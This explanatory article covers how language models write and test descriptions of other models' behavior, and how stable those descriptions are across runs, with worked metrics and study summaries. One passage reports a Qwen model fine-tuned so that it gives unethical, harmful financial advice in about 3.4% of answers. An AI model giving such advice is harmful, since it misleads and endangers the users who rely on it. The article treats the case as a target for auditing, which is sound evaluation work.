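# How stable are descriptions of a language model's behavior when another language model writes them?

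## What a behavioral description is and how a language model writes one

A behavioral description is a statement in ordinary language of how a language model tends to behave, or how its behavior differs from another model's, such as "gives shorter answers than the previous version." A person can write one after reading enough transcripts, but this takes a long time, so since about 2022 researchers have given the task to another language model, which reads a few dozen outputs and writes down what it finds. The model being studied is the target model, and the model that describes it is the describer (papers also say proposer or hypothesizer). Researchers also use describers because a benchmark measures only what its designers thought to test, and a new release or a model retrained for a narrow purpose may have changed in other ways.

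Suppose two language models each describe the same chat model after reading some of its conversations and comparing them with another model's answers to the same prompts. One writes that the chat model gives "longer, more structured answers", and the other writes that it "avoids taking sides". What can a reader conclude about the chat model from these two descriptions?

Not much yet. The two reports don't contradict each other, so both could be true, and each describer may simply have picked a different thing to mention. They might even have reacted to the same outputs: an answer that sets out the case for and against a policy, with a heading for each, is longer and more structured than an answer that picks a side. But perhaps one describer happened to draw coding questions, where there are no sides to take, and the other a batch of questions about gun laws. Or their instructions differed.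 Or one of the two is wrong. Nothing in the wording of the reports tells these possibilities apart. To find out, someone has to run the describers again with one thing changed at a time, and has to check each claim against outputs that neither describer has read. (A claim is one separately checkable assertion, so "longer, more structured answers" already contains two.)

Real pairs of descriptions can be just as hard to match. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ran two description methods on the stable and preview versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One method reported that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", and the other reported that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters. Both describe the same change, because chat models draw tables with pipes and hyphens, but a reader who didn't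 know that would take them for separate findings. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the change by counting tables directly. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's.

### From prompts to a tested description

The published procedures differ a good deal in their details but follow roughly the same steps, and at each step someone has to make a choice that could reasonably have been different.

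Researchers first choose a prompt bank, the collection of prompts used to elicit the target's behavior. Kempf and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used statements about personality and values, questions that play on common misconceptions, and the opening words of Wikipedia sentences. The bank limits which behaviors can appear, since a model's reticence about politics won't show in its answers to arithmetic questions. The text around a prompt also matters. Pope and colleagues ask the target whether each personality statement is "something you would say", which more or less invites it to talk about itself.

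Then the target and the comparison model answer the prompts. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt will usually get a different answer the next time. The experimenter decides how much randomness to allow, how many answers to collect, and where to cut them off. Pope and colleagues stopped answers at 112 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to save memory and money; Kempf and colleagues allowed 1,024. Under the shorter limit, a model that would have written 600 tokens and one that would have written 150 both stop at 112, so the describer can't tell that one would have written more.

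The describer then reads a sample of these outputs, usually a small one. Researchers must choose the describer, its instruction, how many outputs it reads, which ones, in what order, and whether it sees them as matched pairs or as two separate groups. Pope and colleagues ask the describer for differences in content and meaning "more than stylistic or formatting differences". In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) instead ask for axes of variation on which a person could easily place one output higher than another. These two instructions would probably produce different lists.

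A few dozen samples produce many statements, often near-duplicates, which the procedure has to merge. Typically a program converts each statement into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that statements with similar meanings get similar numbers, groups the statements whose numbers are close, and has a language model write one statement per group. The result depends on how similar statements must be to share a group, and on which wording is kept when, for example, "uses tables" and "organizes information clearly" are grouped together. Merging also tends to drop a difference that showed up in only one sample, even if it was the one worth knowing about.

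The last step is to test the description. A judge, also a language model, receives the description and a set of held-out outputs, which the describer never saw, and decides which model's behavior each output matches. A description that fits only the few answers in the sample should fail. The experimenter must choose the judge, decide whether it sees one output at a time or two side by side, and set a pass mark.

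Few of these choices have a right answer. Using twenty outputs, for example, is no more correct than using thirty. So it matters whether the description would have been the same under another choice.

### AUC, stability and validity

The usual score in a test that rates outputs one at a time is the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen output from the described model a higher score than a randomly chosen output from the other model.

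For example, a judge might rate how well four held-out outputs fit the description "avoids taking sides" on a scale from 0 to 100. It gives the target's two outputs 80 and 40, and the other model's two outputs 60 and 20. Matching each target output with each of the other model's gives four pairs: 80 and 60, 80 and 20, 40 and 60, and 40 and 20. The target's output scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. A tie counts as half, so if the judge had given the target's weaker output 60 instead of 40, the AUC would be 3.5/4, or 0.875. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and an AUC of 1.0 means every target output scored higher than every output from the other model.

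The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Ratings of 51 and 49 against 50 and 48 would also give 0.75, so a high AUC does not necessarily mean that the models differ by a lot. Four outputs are also too few to show that the models differ, because if the same four scores were assigned to the two models at random, the AUC would be 0.75 or higher a third of the time. Experimenters therefore use many more outputs and apply a significance test. They usually test many descriptions at once, so they make the test stricter to allow for descriptions that pass by chance. A validated description is one whose held-out AUC is significantly above 0.5 after that correction.

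Stability is the degree to which repeated descriptions of the same target make the same claims when something that should not matter has changed, such as which twenty conversations the describer read. Deciding whether two differently worded claims are the same requires its own measure. Validity is the degree to which a description is true of the target, and a description can have either property without the other.

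A description can be stable but false. A describer that can't follow algebra and mistakes a confident tone for competence would write "more accurate" every time it read a sample from a target that answers math problems confidently and wrongly. Dunlap and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, rated Llama 3 as the technically more accurate of two models on a question about a parabola, although Llama 3 had the parabola opening in the wrong direction. A describer with that weakness would presumably misjudge the next sample as well.

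Descriptions can be valid without being stable. A target might write longer answers, draw more tables, decline to take sides and end every reply with a question. A describer asked for the single most striking difference may name a different one on each run. Each description would be true, but someone who read only one couldn't tell that there were other differences, or that another run could have reported one of those instead.

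A high AUC is, at best, evidence of validity. A single run can't show whether its descriptions are stable, however well they score, because measuring stability requires comparing runs.

### The origin in describing differences between texts

The method began as a way to describe text in general, with language models' outputs as one possible application. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) set the task of finding a phrase, such as "is military-related", that is more often true of texts in one collection than in another. They defined a phrase's classification accuracy as how often people, shown one text drawn from each collection, consider the text from the described collection to fit the phrase better. This is nearly the same as the AUC, except that people compare the two texts directly, whereas an AUC compares scores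 that a judge gave to each text separately.

Zhong and colleagues used GPT-3 as the describer. It could take in only 2,048 tokens, so they showed it five texts from each collection and had it complete the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1 ...". Ten texts are weak evidence for a claim about thousands, so they ran thirty prompts with different texts and took two completions from each, which gave sixty candidate phrases. They stopped GPT-3 at the first comma or full stop so that each candidate contained a single claim. A second model, UnifiedQA, then checked every candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, and the five best went into the output.

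On 54 classification datasets for which people had already written descriptions, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without special training or checking came close to the human description in 7% of cases. With both, it came close in 61% of cases, and the 175-billion-parameter version did so in 76%. GPT-3 is much worse at writing descriptions than current models, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would do without special training or checking. Later work kept the division of labor, in which one model proposes descriptions from a few examples and another checks them on many.

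A year later, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, made two additions that have also lasted. They put the user's goal into the describer's prompt, because a true difference may be useless. For example, if the goal is to learn how high-scoring student essays differ in style from low-scoring ones, "achieves higher scores" is true by definition, so the user learns nothing from it. They also split each collection in half. Their system proposed and filtered descriptions using only the exploration half, and human raters checked the results on the validation half.

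The 2023 paper has a formula for what it calls validity. Let T(h, x) be how certain raters are, from 0 to 1, that description h is true of text x. Then

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over collection A − average of T(h, x) over collection B,

with both averages taken over the validation half. If raters find "mentions feelings of paranoia" true of 30% of the reports on drug A and 10% of the reports on drug B, V is 0.2. This is a narrower notion than truth of the target, since it depends on the texts in the collection and on the raters' reading of them, but it is a workable way to check one claim. Zhong and colleagues assembled 675 problems for such a system, and among the airline reviews, doctors' notes and rap lyrics there were also pairs in which both collections consisted of language model outputs, one model's generations against another's.

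### VibeCheck

VibeCheck compares two models. Dunlap and colleagues call a description a "vibe" and write it as an axis with a low and a high end, such as tone running from formal to friendly. Their main data come from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt, so each item is a prompt with two outputs.

The describer, GPT-4o, reads the items in batches of five, with twenty items per round in the standard setting, and typically proposes five to ten axes for each batch. A clustering program and further calls to GPT-4o then remove overlaps and shorten the list, normally to ten axes. The largest Chatbot Arena comparison had 839 items. GPT-4o reads at most 60 of them in three rounds of twenty, so the rest can influence the list of axes only through the testing.

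Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, do that testing. Each compares the two outputs and marks which is higher on the axis, or that the axis doesn't apply. Each judge makes the comparison twice, once in each order, and a verdict that flips with the order counts as a tie. The procedure drops an axis if the judges agree on it little more than they would by chance, or if it hardly separates the two models.

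VibeCheck differs in its next step, in which a simple statistical classifier uses the surviving axes to predict which model wrote each output. VibeCheck sends the items that the classifier gets wrong back to GPT-4o, along with the existing axes and an instruction to find differences they don't cover. The second round's material therefore depends on the first round's results. If two runs start with slightly different axes, the classifier will make different mistakes, GPT-4o will read different items, and the lists of axes may drift further apart, even though looking for missed differences is a sensible procedure in each run.

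### The audit pipeline of Pope and colleagues

Pope and colleagues study what else changes when someone alters a model by retraining it or editing a fact in its weights. They call the alteration an intervention and compare the model before and after it.

The pipeline sorts the prompt bank into contexts, which are groups of prompts on related subjects, either by clustering the prompts' embeddings or by using the bank's existing categories. The personality statements, for instance, come in 135 categories. Within each context, the pipeline assigns some prompts to writing descriptions and the rest to testing them, so that answers to the same question can't end up in both parts. GPT-5 then reads 20 responses from each model and writes one description of at most about 100 words for that context.

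Zhong and colleagues cut their describer off at the first comma, but nothing here limits GPT-5 to one claim per description, and it makes several. In one description of a model trained on reasoning traces, GPT-5 writes that the original model adds narrative asides, makes sweeping or contradictory statements and occasionally endorses something problematic, while the retrained model analyzes step by step, sets explicit ethical limits and talks about transparency and trust. That description contains at least six claims, which pass or fail together.

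A separate, cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, acts as the judge. It gets the description and one held-out prompt with its response, isn't told which model wrote the response, and returns a number from 0 to 100. It does this 80 to 400 times per description, depending on the experiment, and a rank test then checks whether the AUC is above 0.5.

With 135 descriptions and the usual 5% threshold, about seven would pass by luck even if the two models were identical. The pipeline limits these false positives with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each description has a p-value, the probability of getting an AUC at least that high if the description were useless. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of M with a limit of 0.05 × i/M. For 135 descriptions, the limit is about 0.00037 for the smallest p-value and 0.0037 for the tenth. Every description up to the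 last one that meets its limit counts as validated, and on average no more than about 5% of those should be false positives. Pope and colleagues also test validated descriptions on outputs from other contexts, to see whether the difference appears outside the subject where GPT-5 found it.

A hundred long descriptions are too many for most readers, so GPT-5 finally condenses the validated ones into a short table of themes. The judge does not check these themes, and Pope and colleagues leave testing them to future work. The table is the part of the output a busy reader is most likely to look at, and it is untested even though it summarizes tested statements. The pipeline also has an optional setting that periodically tells GPT-5 which themes it has already covered and asks for others. With that setting on, the description of one context depends partly on which contexts came before it.

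### Two routes from outputs to descriptions

Kempf and colleagues set two methods side by side, both of which start from the same 1,000 WildChat prompts with one response per model.

In the method that uses a language model throughout, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of responses separately and lists the differences it finds. Before grouping these notes, the program replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" fall into the same group. Gemini 2.5 Flash then writes one description for each group, and the program counts the original notes to determine which model the description applies to. If fewer than 65% of the notes point to the same model, the program discards the group. Any one sample has much less influence than it would if a single prompt contained twenty responses, because each description is based on notes about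 many different pairs.

The rival method uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. This neural network learns to represent a language model's internal activity at each token as a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and to reconstruct the activity from that list. Because so few entries can be nonzero at once, each entry, or feature, tends to respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of dogs.

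Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, devised the version that Kempf and colleagues adapt. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes both models' outputs, and an autoencoder with 65,536 features records which features are active inside the reader. The method therefore needs the target's text but not its internals. For each feature, the program compares the share of each model's outputs in which it was active, then keeps the features with the widest gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash relabels those features using examples of text that do and don't activate them, and turns the labels into 40 descriptions. Jiang and colleagues gave the reader only the responses. Kempf and colleagues add the prompt, on the grounds that the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

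Given the same texts, the reader and the autoencoder should pick out the same features every time, so random variation can arise mainly when Gemini 2.5 Flash puts those features into words. With new texts, the features themselves can also change.

The same judge evaluates descriptions from both methods. It sees a prompt and two responses in random order, and picks the response that fits the description better, or neither. It does this once on the original material, to discard descriptions that contradict the data they were based on, and once on 500 held-out prompts. Pope and colleagues used models from different developers to write and judge descriptions, but here Gemini 2.5 Flash does both. If it misreads something when writing a description, it may well repeat the mistake when checking it.

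## How to measure whether two descriptions agree

When a describer is run twice, the two texts can agree in their words, in their claims, or in how well they do on average when a judge tests them. They can agree in one of these ways and not in the others. Stability is about claims, but researchers often compare words or scores instead because that is easier.

### Wording

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets. It is the number of items in both sets divided by the number of items in at least one of them, and it ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets). It can compare the wording of two texts by treating each as a set of words. "The target gives longer answers than the other model" and "The target gives shorter answers than the other model" share seven of their nine distinct words, so their index is 0.78, but they contradict each other. "Its replies run to more words"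 means the same as the first sentence but shares no words with it, so their index is 0.

Describers vary their wording a lot. Pope and colleagues compared the validated descriptions from one run using a word-level Jaccard measure, on which higher values mean less overlap. The descriptions scored between 0.87 and 0.91, although they all concerned the same two models and many made related points.

Embeddings cope better with synonyms. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

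cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results, and |u| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. A value near 1 means that the embeddings point in almost the same direction. An embedding reflects a text's topic as well as its claims, and two reports on the same chat model share a topic, so "longer answers" and "shorter answers" would probably score high on this measure too.

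Descriptions can have a high average cosine similarity and still differ considerably in the themes they identify. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, Jain, Suh and colleagues (2025) had three language models identify the themes of an interview about art therapy with ketamine, six times each. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average cosine between runs was 0.953, though this may be too high, because the individual values they plot lie mostly between 0.78 and 0.91. They treated themes from different runs as the same if their cosine was above 0.70, and kept those that recurred in at least half of the runs. Of Gemini's six such themes, two appeared in five of the six runs, but the other four appeared in only three or four, so a reader with a single run would probably have missed some of them.

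The cosine also depends on what the describer has to write about. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) had DeepSeek answer the same 44 questions about one paper eight times. The cosine between runs averaged 0.664 overall, but 0.921 for the paper's publication details and less for questions that called for an assessment. A behavioral description is more like an assessment. A reader also can't tell from a cosine how many claims two runs had in common.

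### Claims

A researcher can compare claims directly by splitting each description into claims, deciding which ones match across the two runs, and computing the Jaccard index on claims instead of words. If each run lists 10 claims and 6 match, there are 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 different claims, and the index is 6/14, or 0.43. The index is lower than the 60% of each list that matches because it divides by all 14 claims, including the 8 that appear in only one list.

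*Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) compared ten reports that one system wrote from the same prompt by searching the web and summarizing the results. Across the 45 pairs of reports, the median Jaccard index was about 0.12 for the people, organizations and other entities they named, and just over 0.01 for the web pages they cited. If two reports name the same number of entities, an index of 0.12 means that about a fifth of the entities in each report also appear in the other.

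When two lists differ in length, the Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient can give very different scores. If one run lists 3 claims and the other lists those 3 and 7 more, the Jaccard index is 0.30. The overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared claims by the length of the shorter list, is 1.0. Someone who only wants to know whether the short list's claims appear again in the other run might prefer the overlap coefficient, but an auditor looking for unexpected side effects would care about the 7 claims missing from the short list.

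Neither measure tests whether a description is accurate. *When Stability Fails* (2026) used both on lists of genes that language models selected from experimental data. On one borderline task, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each selected the same genes in every run, so each model's overlap coefficient between runs was 1.00. The overlap with the list from DESeq2, a standard statistical program, was 0.25 for ChatGPT, 1.00 for Gemini and 0.00 for Claude.

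Splitting a text into claims adds some noise, because a language model usually does the splitting and doesn't always split the same text the same way. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracted claims three times from the same written reasoning. The average Jaccard index between extractions was 0.79 in one case and 0.89 in another. The procedure merged claims only if they were identical, so rewording probably explains part of the shortfall from 1. Still, if someone split two copies of one description separately, the index might well be below 1. Asking the describer for a numbered list of single claims would avoid most of this noise.

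The index also depends on what counts as a match. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) had GPT-4 compare pairs of short descriptions and gave 1 point for a similar meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an irrelevant one. Suppose that two of the unmatched pairs in the example with ten claims each are related, as "uses tables" and "organizes information clearly" might be. Giving each pair half credit would raise the number of matches to 7 and the index to 7/13, or 0.54.

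### How well a model can match claims

Pope and colleagues compared a language model's judgments of whether descriptions matched with people's judgments. They took two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and told one to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as being politically conservative or interested in music. After the pipeline had described the difference, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each description named the planted trait. Pope and colleagues then picked 30 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted and 30 that it had rejected, and two of them rated all 60. One agreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 83% of the descriptions and the other on 77%, and the two raters agreed with each other on 77%.

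These percentages are less impressive than they look, because two people who each answered yes or no by tossing a coin would agree about half of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave the same proportion of yes answers but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Gemini said yes to exactly half of the 60 descriptions, so p_e is 0.5 however often the human rater said yes. The first author and Gemini agreed on 50 of the 60, so their kappa is (0.833 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.67. Kappa was 0.53 for the second author and Gemini, and 0.55 for the two authors. A common rule of thumb treats values from 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate and from 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial.

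Gemini matched descriptions to traits about as well as a person did, but the people didn't agree very well with each other. All three raters gave the same answer on only 41 of the 60 descriptions, because some matches are hard to judge. For example, it's unclear whether a description that mentions respect for expertise names the trait "willing to defer to authorities".

Comparing two lists also takes more comparisons than looking for one known trait, because two lists of 10 claims contain 100 possible pairs. If the matcher wrongly accepted 5% of unrelated pairs, it would find about five false matches between two lists with nothing in common. If each false match involved different claims, the Jaccard index would be 5/15, or 0.33, not far below the 0.43 for the lists that really shared six claims.

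### Scores

Comparing mean AUC avoids the problems of matching claims, but it doesn't measure whether two runs agree. The two runs that shared 6 of their 10 claims could both have a mean AUC of 0.74, and so could two runs that shared none.

The average AUC can stay almost the same even when many fewer descriptions name the planted trait. Descriptions that Gemini judged to name the trait had an average AUC of 0.96, and the others averaged 0.90. Given those figures, a run in which 80% of descriptions named the trait would average about 0.95, and a run in which only half did would average 0.93. Someone who saw only the averages would think the two runs had produced nearly the same descriptions. Pope and colleagues use AUCs to analyze reproducibility, so their analysis doesn't show whether different runs produced the same claims.

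Scores are more useful when compared output by output. In an appendix, Pope and colleagues describe a method for finding redundant descriptions within a run. They collect a fixed set of outputs, half from each model, and have the judge score every output under every validated description. Each description's list of scores is its score vector. If two descriptions make the same claim in different words, the judge should give high scores to the same outputs, and the Pearson correlation between the vectors should be close to 1. The correlation is 0 if the scores have no linear relationship and −1 if one set falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Pope and colleagues use the correlations to sort the descriptions into three to eight groups and show the reader one from each group. The same calculation would work for descriptions from two different runs.

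*Explaining Datasets in Words* uses yes-or-no judgments of whether a description fits each text, and compares two descriptions by their F1 score. If one description fits 40 texts, another fits 50, and 36 texts fit both, the F1 score is 2 × 36 / (40 + 50), or 0.80. Like the correlation, this score compares how the descriptions apply to texts and ignores their wording.

Unfortunately, a high correlation doesn't always mean that two descriptions make the same claim. Any two descriptions that separate the models well will give high scores to the target's outputs and low scores to the other model's, as in these invented scores:

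| Output | "Writes longer answers" | "Avoids taking sides" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Target, first | 90 | 80 |
| Target, second | 80 | 90 |
| Other model, first | 20 | 10 |
| Other model, second | 10 | 20 |

The correlation is 0.96, even though the claims are different and, within each model, the longer answer takes sides more. Computing the correlation separately for each model's outputs is a sensible precaution. Here it would be −1 both times, but with only two outputs per model it can only be 1 or −1, so a real comparison would need many more. Pope and colleagues probably make the problem worse by instructing the judge to rate how well a text matches one model as opposed to the other, rather than how long or how neutral the text is.

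### A baseline from other targets

Suppose that, on some measure of claim overlap, descriptions of the same target agree at 0.60 and descriptions of different targets agree at 0.45. (Both numbers are invented.) Most of the agreement then comes from claims that the describer makes about nearly any model, such as "more detailed" or "better structured", and only 0.15 is specific to this target. Using 0.45 as the chance level in the kappa formula gives (0.60 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.27.

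Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that a reliability figure can be misleading without a baseline. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points that each answer might contain. Zhu computed KR-20, a statistic from educational testing that is high when the items on a test tend to rank people in the same order. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts, which gave almost the same value, 0.5231, so the judge's errors don't explain why the figure was modest. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

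Zhu therefore recommends reporting the value that an error-free judge would get on the same material. Behavioral descriptions have no known correct answers, so descriptions of other targets have to serve as the baseline. Zhu's result is also a reason to distrust universal pass marks. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable and a low value as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, but Zhu points out that this value also depends on how much the scored material varies.

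Baseline targets should be plausible alternatives to the target, and they should be described using the same prompts, comparison model and describer. Comparing descriptions of a chat model with descriptions of a model that produces gibberish would give a very low baseline and make almost any describer look good. A high baseline doesn't prove that the shared claims are false. Two chat models may both write longer answers than the comparison model, in which case "longer answers" is true of both but doesn't help tell them apart.

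Both averages should come from many pairs of runs, because a single pair can be misleading. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had three language models choose the best of five answers to each question, and repeated this 100 times, changing only the random seed. Agreement among the three was between 0.395 and 0.469 in the middle half of the repetitions, but ranged from 0.167 to 1.00 overall. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, compares the labels from every pair among 20 equivalent instructions and reports the spread as well as the mean. The same could be done for claims. Ten runs make 45 pairs, but each run is in nine of them, so the uncertainty is larger than with 45 independent comparisons.

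### Changing several things at once

Changing one thing at a time can show what caused a disagreement, but the result may apply only to the conditions that stayed fixed. For example, new instructions might hardly affect one describer and completely change what another reports. A crossed design can detect this because it tests every combination. With three describers, three instructions and four samples, there are 36 combinations per target. If there are several targets, the experimenter gives them all the same sets of prompts, so that the first sample from each target contains answers to the same questions.

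The analysis needs a number for each description. To study a claim, one could rate how prominently each description makes it, say from 0 for absent to 10 for the main point. The rating Y then breaks down as follows:

Y = μ + T + D + I + S + TD + TI + TS + e

Here μ is the overall average, and T, D, I and S are the amounts by which a particular target, describer, instruction or sample raises or lowers the rating. TD is the interaction between target and describer, which covers the case where one describer notices the behavior in one target but not in another. TI and TS are the corresponding interactions for instructions and samples, and e is everything else, including chance. If these parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, so the experimenter can estimate how much each contributes.

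This method comes from generalizability theory, which education researchers developed to find out how far a student's mark depends on the student and how far on the examiner or the choice of questions. The target takes the student's place. Here is an invented result for the claim "avoids taking sides":

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Target | 2.0 | 33% |
| Describer | 0.6 | 10% |
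| Instruction | 0.4 | 7% |
| Sample | 0.1 | 2% |
| Target × describer | 1.0 | 17% |
| Target × instruction | 0.5 | 8% |
| Target × sample | 0.4 | 7% |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 17% |

Only the first row reflects real differences between targets. A claim that appeared equally prominently in every description would have zero variance in every row, so it would be perfectly stable but wouldn't help the reader tell the targets apart. The design therefore needs no separate baseline to identify such claims.

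The table also makes it possible to predict how reliable an average over several descriptions would be. With n_d describers, n_i instructions and n_s samples, and writing V for variance,

reliability = V(T) / [V(T) + V(TD)/n_d + V(TI)/n_i + V(TS)/n_s + V(e)/(n_d × n_i × n_s)]

One description gives 2.0/4.9, or 0.41. Ten descriptions from ten different samples, with the same describer and instruction, give 0.55, but eight descriptions from two describers, two instructions and two samples give 0.65. With one describer and one instruction, the figure can't exceed 2.0/3.5, or 0.57, however many samples are used, because more samples don't reduce the first two interactions.

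*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured the same kind of ceiling for benchmarks that a language model scores. With one judge from a panel of nine models, reliability on the chat benchmark MT-Bench would not exceed 0.60, however many questions the benchmark had. If the judge came from the six current models, the limit would be 0.80.

The formula leaves out V(D), V(I) and V(S) because a describer that rates every target one point higher on the claim doesn't change how the targets compare. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes this relative reliability from absolute reliability, which also counts those shifts as error. Someone who reads one description of one target needs the absolute version, which is only 2.0/6.0, or 0.33, in the example.

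A factor can matter through its interactions even when it has little effect on its own. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to three judges' safety ratings of 141 responses. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%. The wording of the instruction contributed less than 0.5% by itself but 12.4% in combination with the judge. It changed different judges' ratings in different directions, so averaging over the judges would have hidden its effect.

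Such percentages don't carry over from one study to another. *CyclicJudge* (2026), for instance, attributes more than 94% of the variance on MT-Bench at its default setting to some judges being stricter than others. Nobody appears to have published a crossed design that measures the claims in behavioral descriptions, so the shares of variance due to describers, instructions and samples are unknown.

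A full design can be expensive and may not be necessary. Messing recommends running a small pilot study, then using a calculation like the one above to choose the main design. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses the same approach to decide whether an audit of chatbots' brand recommendations needs more repetitions, more models or both. In Messing's safety example, compared with a single judge and wording, three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five wordings and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

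Some repetition is still useful, because with one run per combination the experimenter can't separate the most complex interactions from chance. But each repetition has to be a new run. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty point out that fixing the random seed just reproduces one draw from the model's possible answers. Anand ran into a less obvious version of the problem. The service that passed requests to the judges was reusing stored answers, so at first 99.8% of the repeated judgments were identical to the last character and the judges looked perfectly consistent.

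## What changes when the sampled conversations change

A describer can report only what appears in the outputs it reads. If a behavior occurs in a fraction f of the target's outputs, and the describer reads k of them chosen at random, the chance that it sees the behavior at least once is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Each output lacks the behavior with probability 1 − f, and the sample misses the behavior only if all k outputs lack it.

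Kempf and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a copy trained on risky financial advice. One of the resulting descriptions was of a rare but important behavior, that the copy gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. The judge saw this on 3.4% of the held-out prompts (17 of 500), always in the copy's answer. A describer that read 20 of the copy's answers would have a 50% chance (1 − 0.966^20) of seeing any harmful advice, so two describers with separate samples of that size would differ about half of the time on whether they had seen it. The describer in this study worked through 1,000 prompts, which would contain about 34 examples, so it was very likely to see at least one.

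| Share of outputs with the behavior | Chance that 20 outputs include it | Chance that two samples of 20 differ | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 18% | 30% | 299 |
| 3.4% (harmful advice) | 50% | 50% | 87 |
| 13.9% (tables in the Gemini preview) | 95% | 10% | 21 |
| 30% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 9 |

Two samples of 20 conversations are most likely to differ in whether they contain a behavior when it occurs in about 3.4% of conversations. They differ less often on rarer behaviors, but mostly because neither sample contains them. When a behavior occurs in 1% of conversations, the two samples match 70% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases the behavior is absent from both.

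A description may omit a behavior that appears in the sample. One dangerous answer among 20 might look like an accident, and a 100-word limit leaves little room to mention it. Suppose a description includes only behaviors that appear at least three times. It would then include the harmful advice for 3% of samples of 20 outputs, and a 95% chance of including it would require 184 outputs. Even the Gemini tables would appear three or more times in only 54% of samples of 20.

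VibeCheck favors common behaviors by design. GPT-4o reads 20 items in four batches of five, and Dunlap and colleagues keep the axes that come up most often across the batches. A behavior that occurs in 3.4% of items would appear in two or more of the four batches only 12% of the time.

People who read outputs themselves have the same problem. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers about how they judge a model's behavior on open-ended tasks. The researchers often looked at five to ten outputs, which would give them a 16% to 29% chance of seeing the harmful advice. They also said outliers, though rare, matter a great deal for safety. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to enter prompts into ChatGPT hundreds of times to find unusual behavior.

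The formula assumes that the outputs come from random prompts in the bank, but Pope and colleagues draw each sample from a single context. If harmful advice were spread evenly over 135 contexts, the describer would see it in about half of them, and in a different half each run. If all of it were in five contexts about money, about 92% of the answers in those contexts would contain it. The descriptions of those five contexts would probably mention it every time, and the descriptions of the other 130 never would. Sorting prompts by subject can therefore make descriptions more stable if the behavior is common on some subject in the bank.

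### Repeated runs

Pope and colleagues give the most detailed figures on repeated runs. In their experiment with planted traits, they ran the pipeline four times for each of 36 traits, drawing new prompts and generating new descriptions each time. In every run, at least one context about something other than the planted trait produced a description that named the trait. On average, 65% of these off-topic contexts did. Differences between runs accounted for only 0.7% of the variance in recovery, while the choice of trait accounted for 81.5%.

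This is good evidence that the recovery rate is stable. When describers named a trait often in one run, they usually did so in the next. However, every prompt came with an instruction to show the trait, so the trait could influence every response. That makes it much easier to find than something that happens 3.4% of the time. The recovery rate also doesn't show whether describers named the trait in the same contexts each time. Two runs could both have a recovery rate of about 65% and agree on every context. But if describers had an independent 65% chance of naming the trait in each context, the two runs would have about the same recovery rate and agree on only about 55% of contexts.

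Pope and colleagues also ran the pipeline three times on each of three real interventions. The first, reasoning distillation, trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The second changed ten facts in the weights of Llama 3 8B, and the third trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. The average AUCs of the three runs were 0.592, 0.589 and 0.594, and differences between runs explained 0.02% of the variance in AUC. Pope and colleagues conclude that their method is "highly reproducible".

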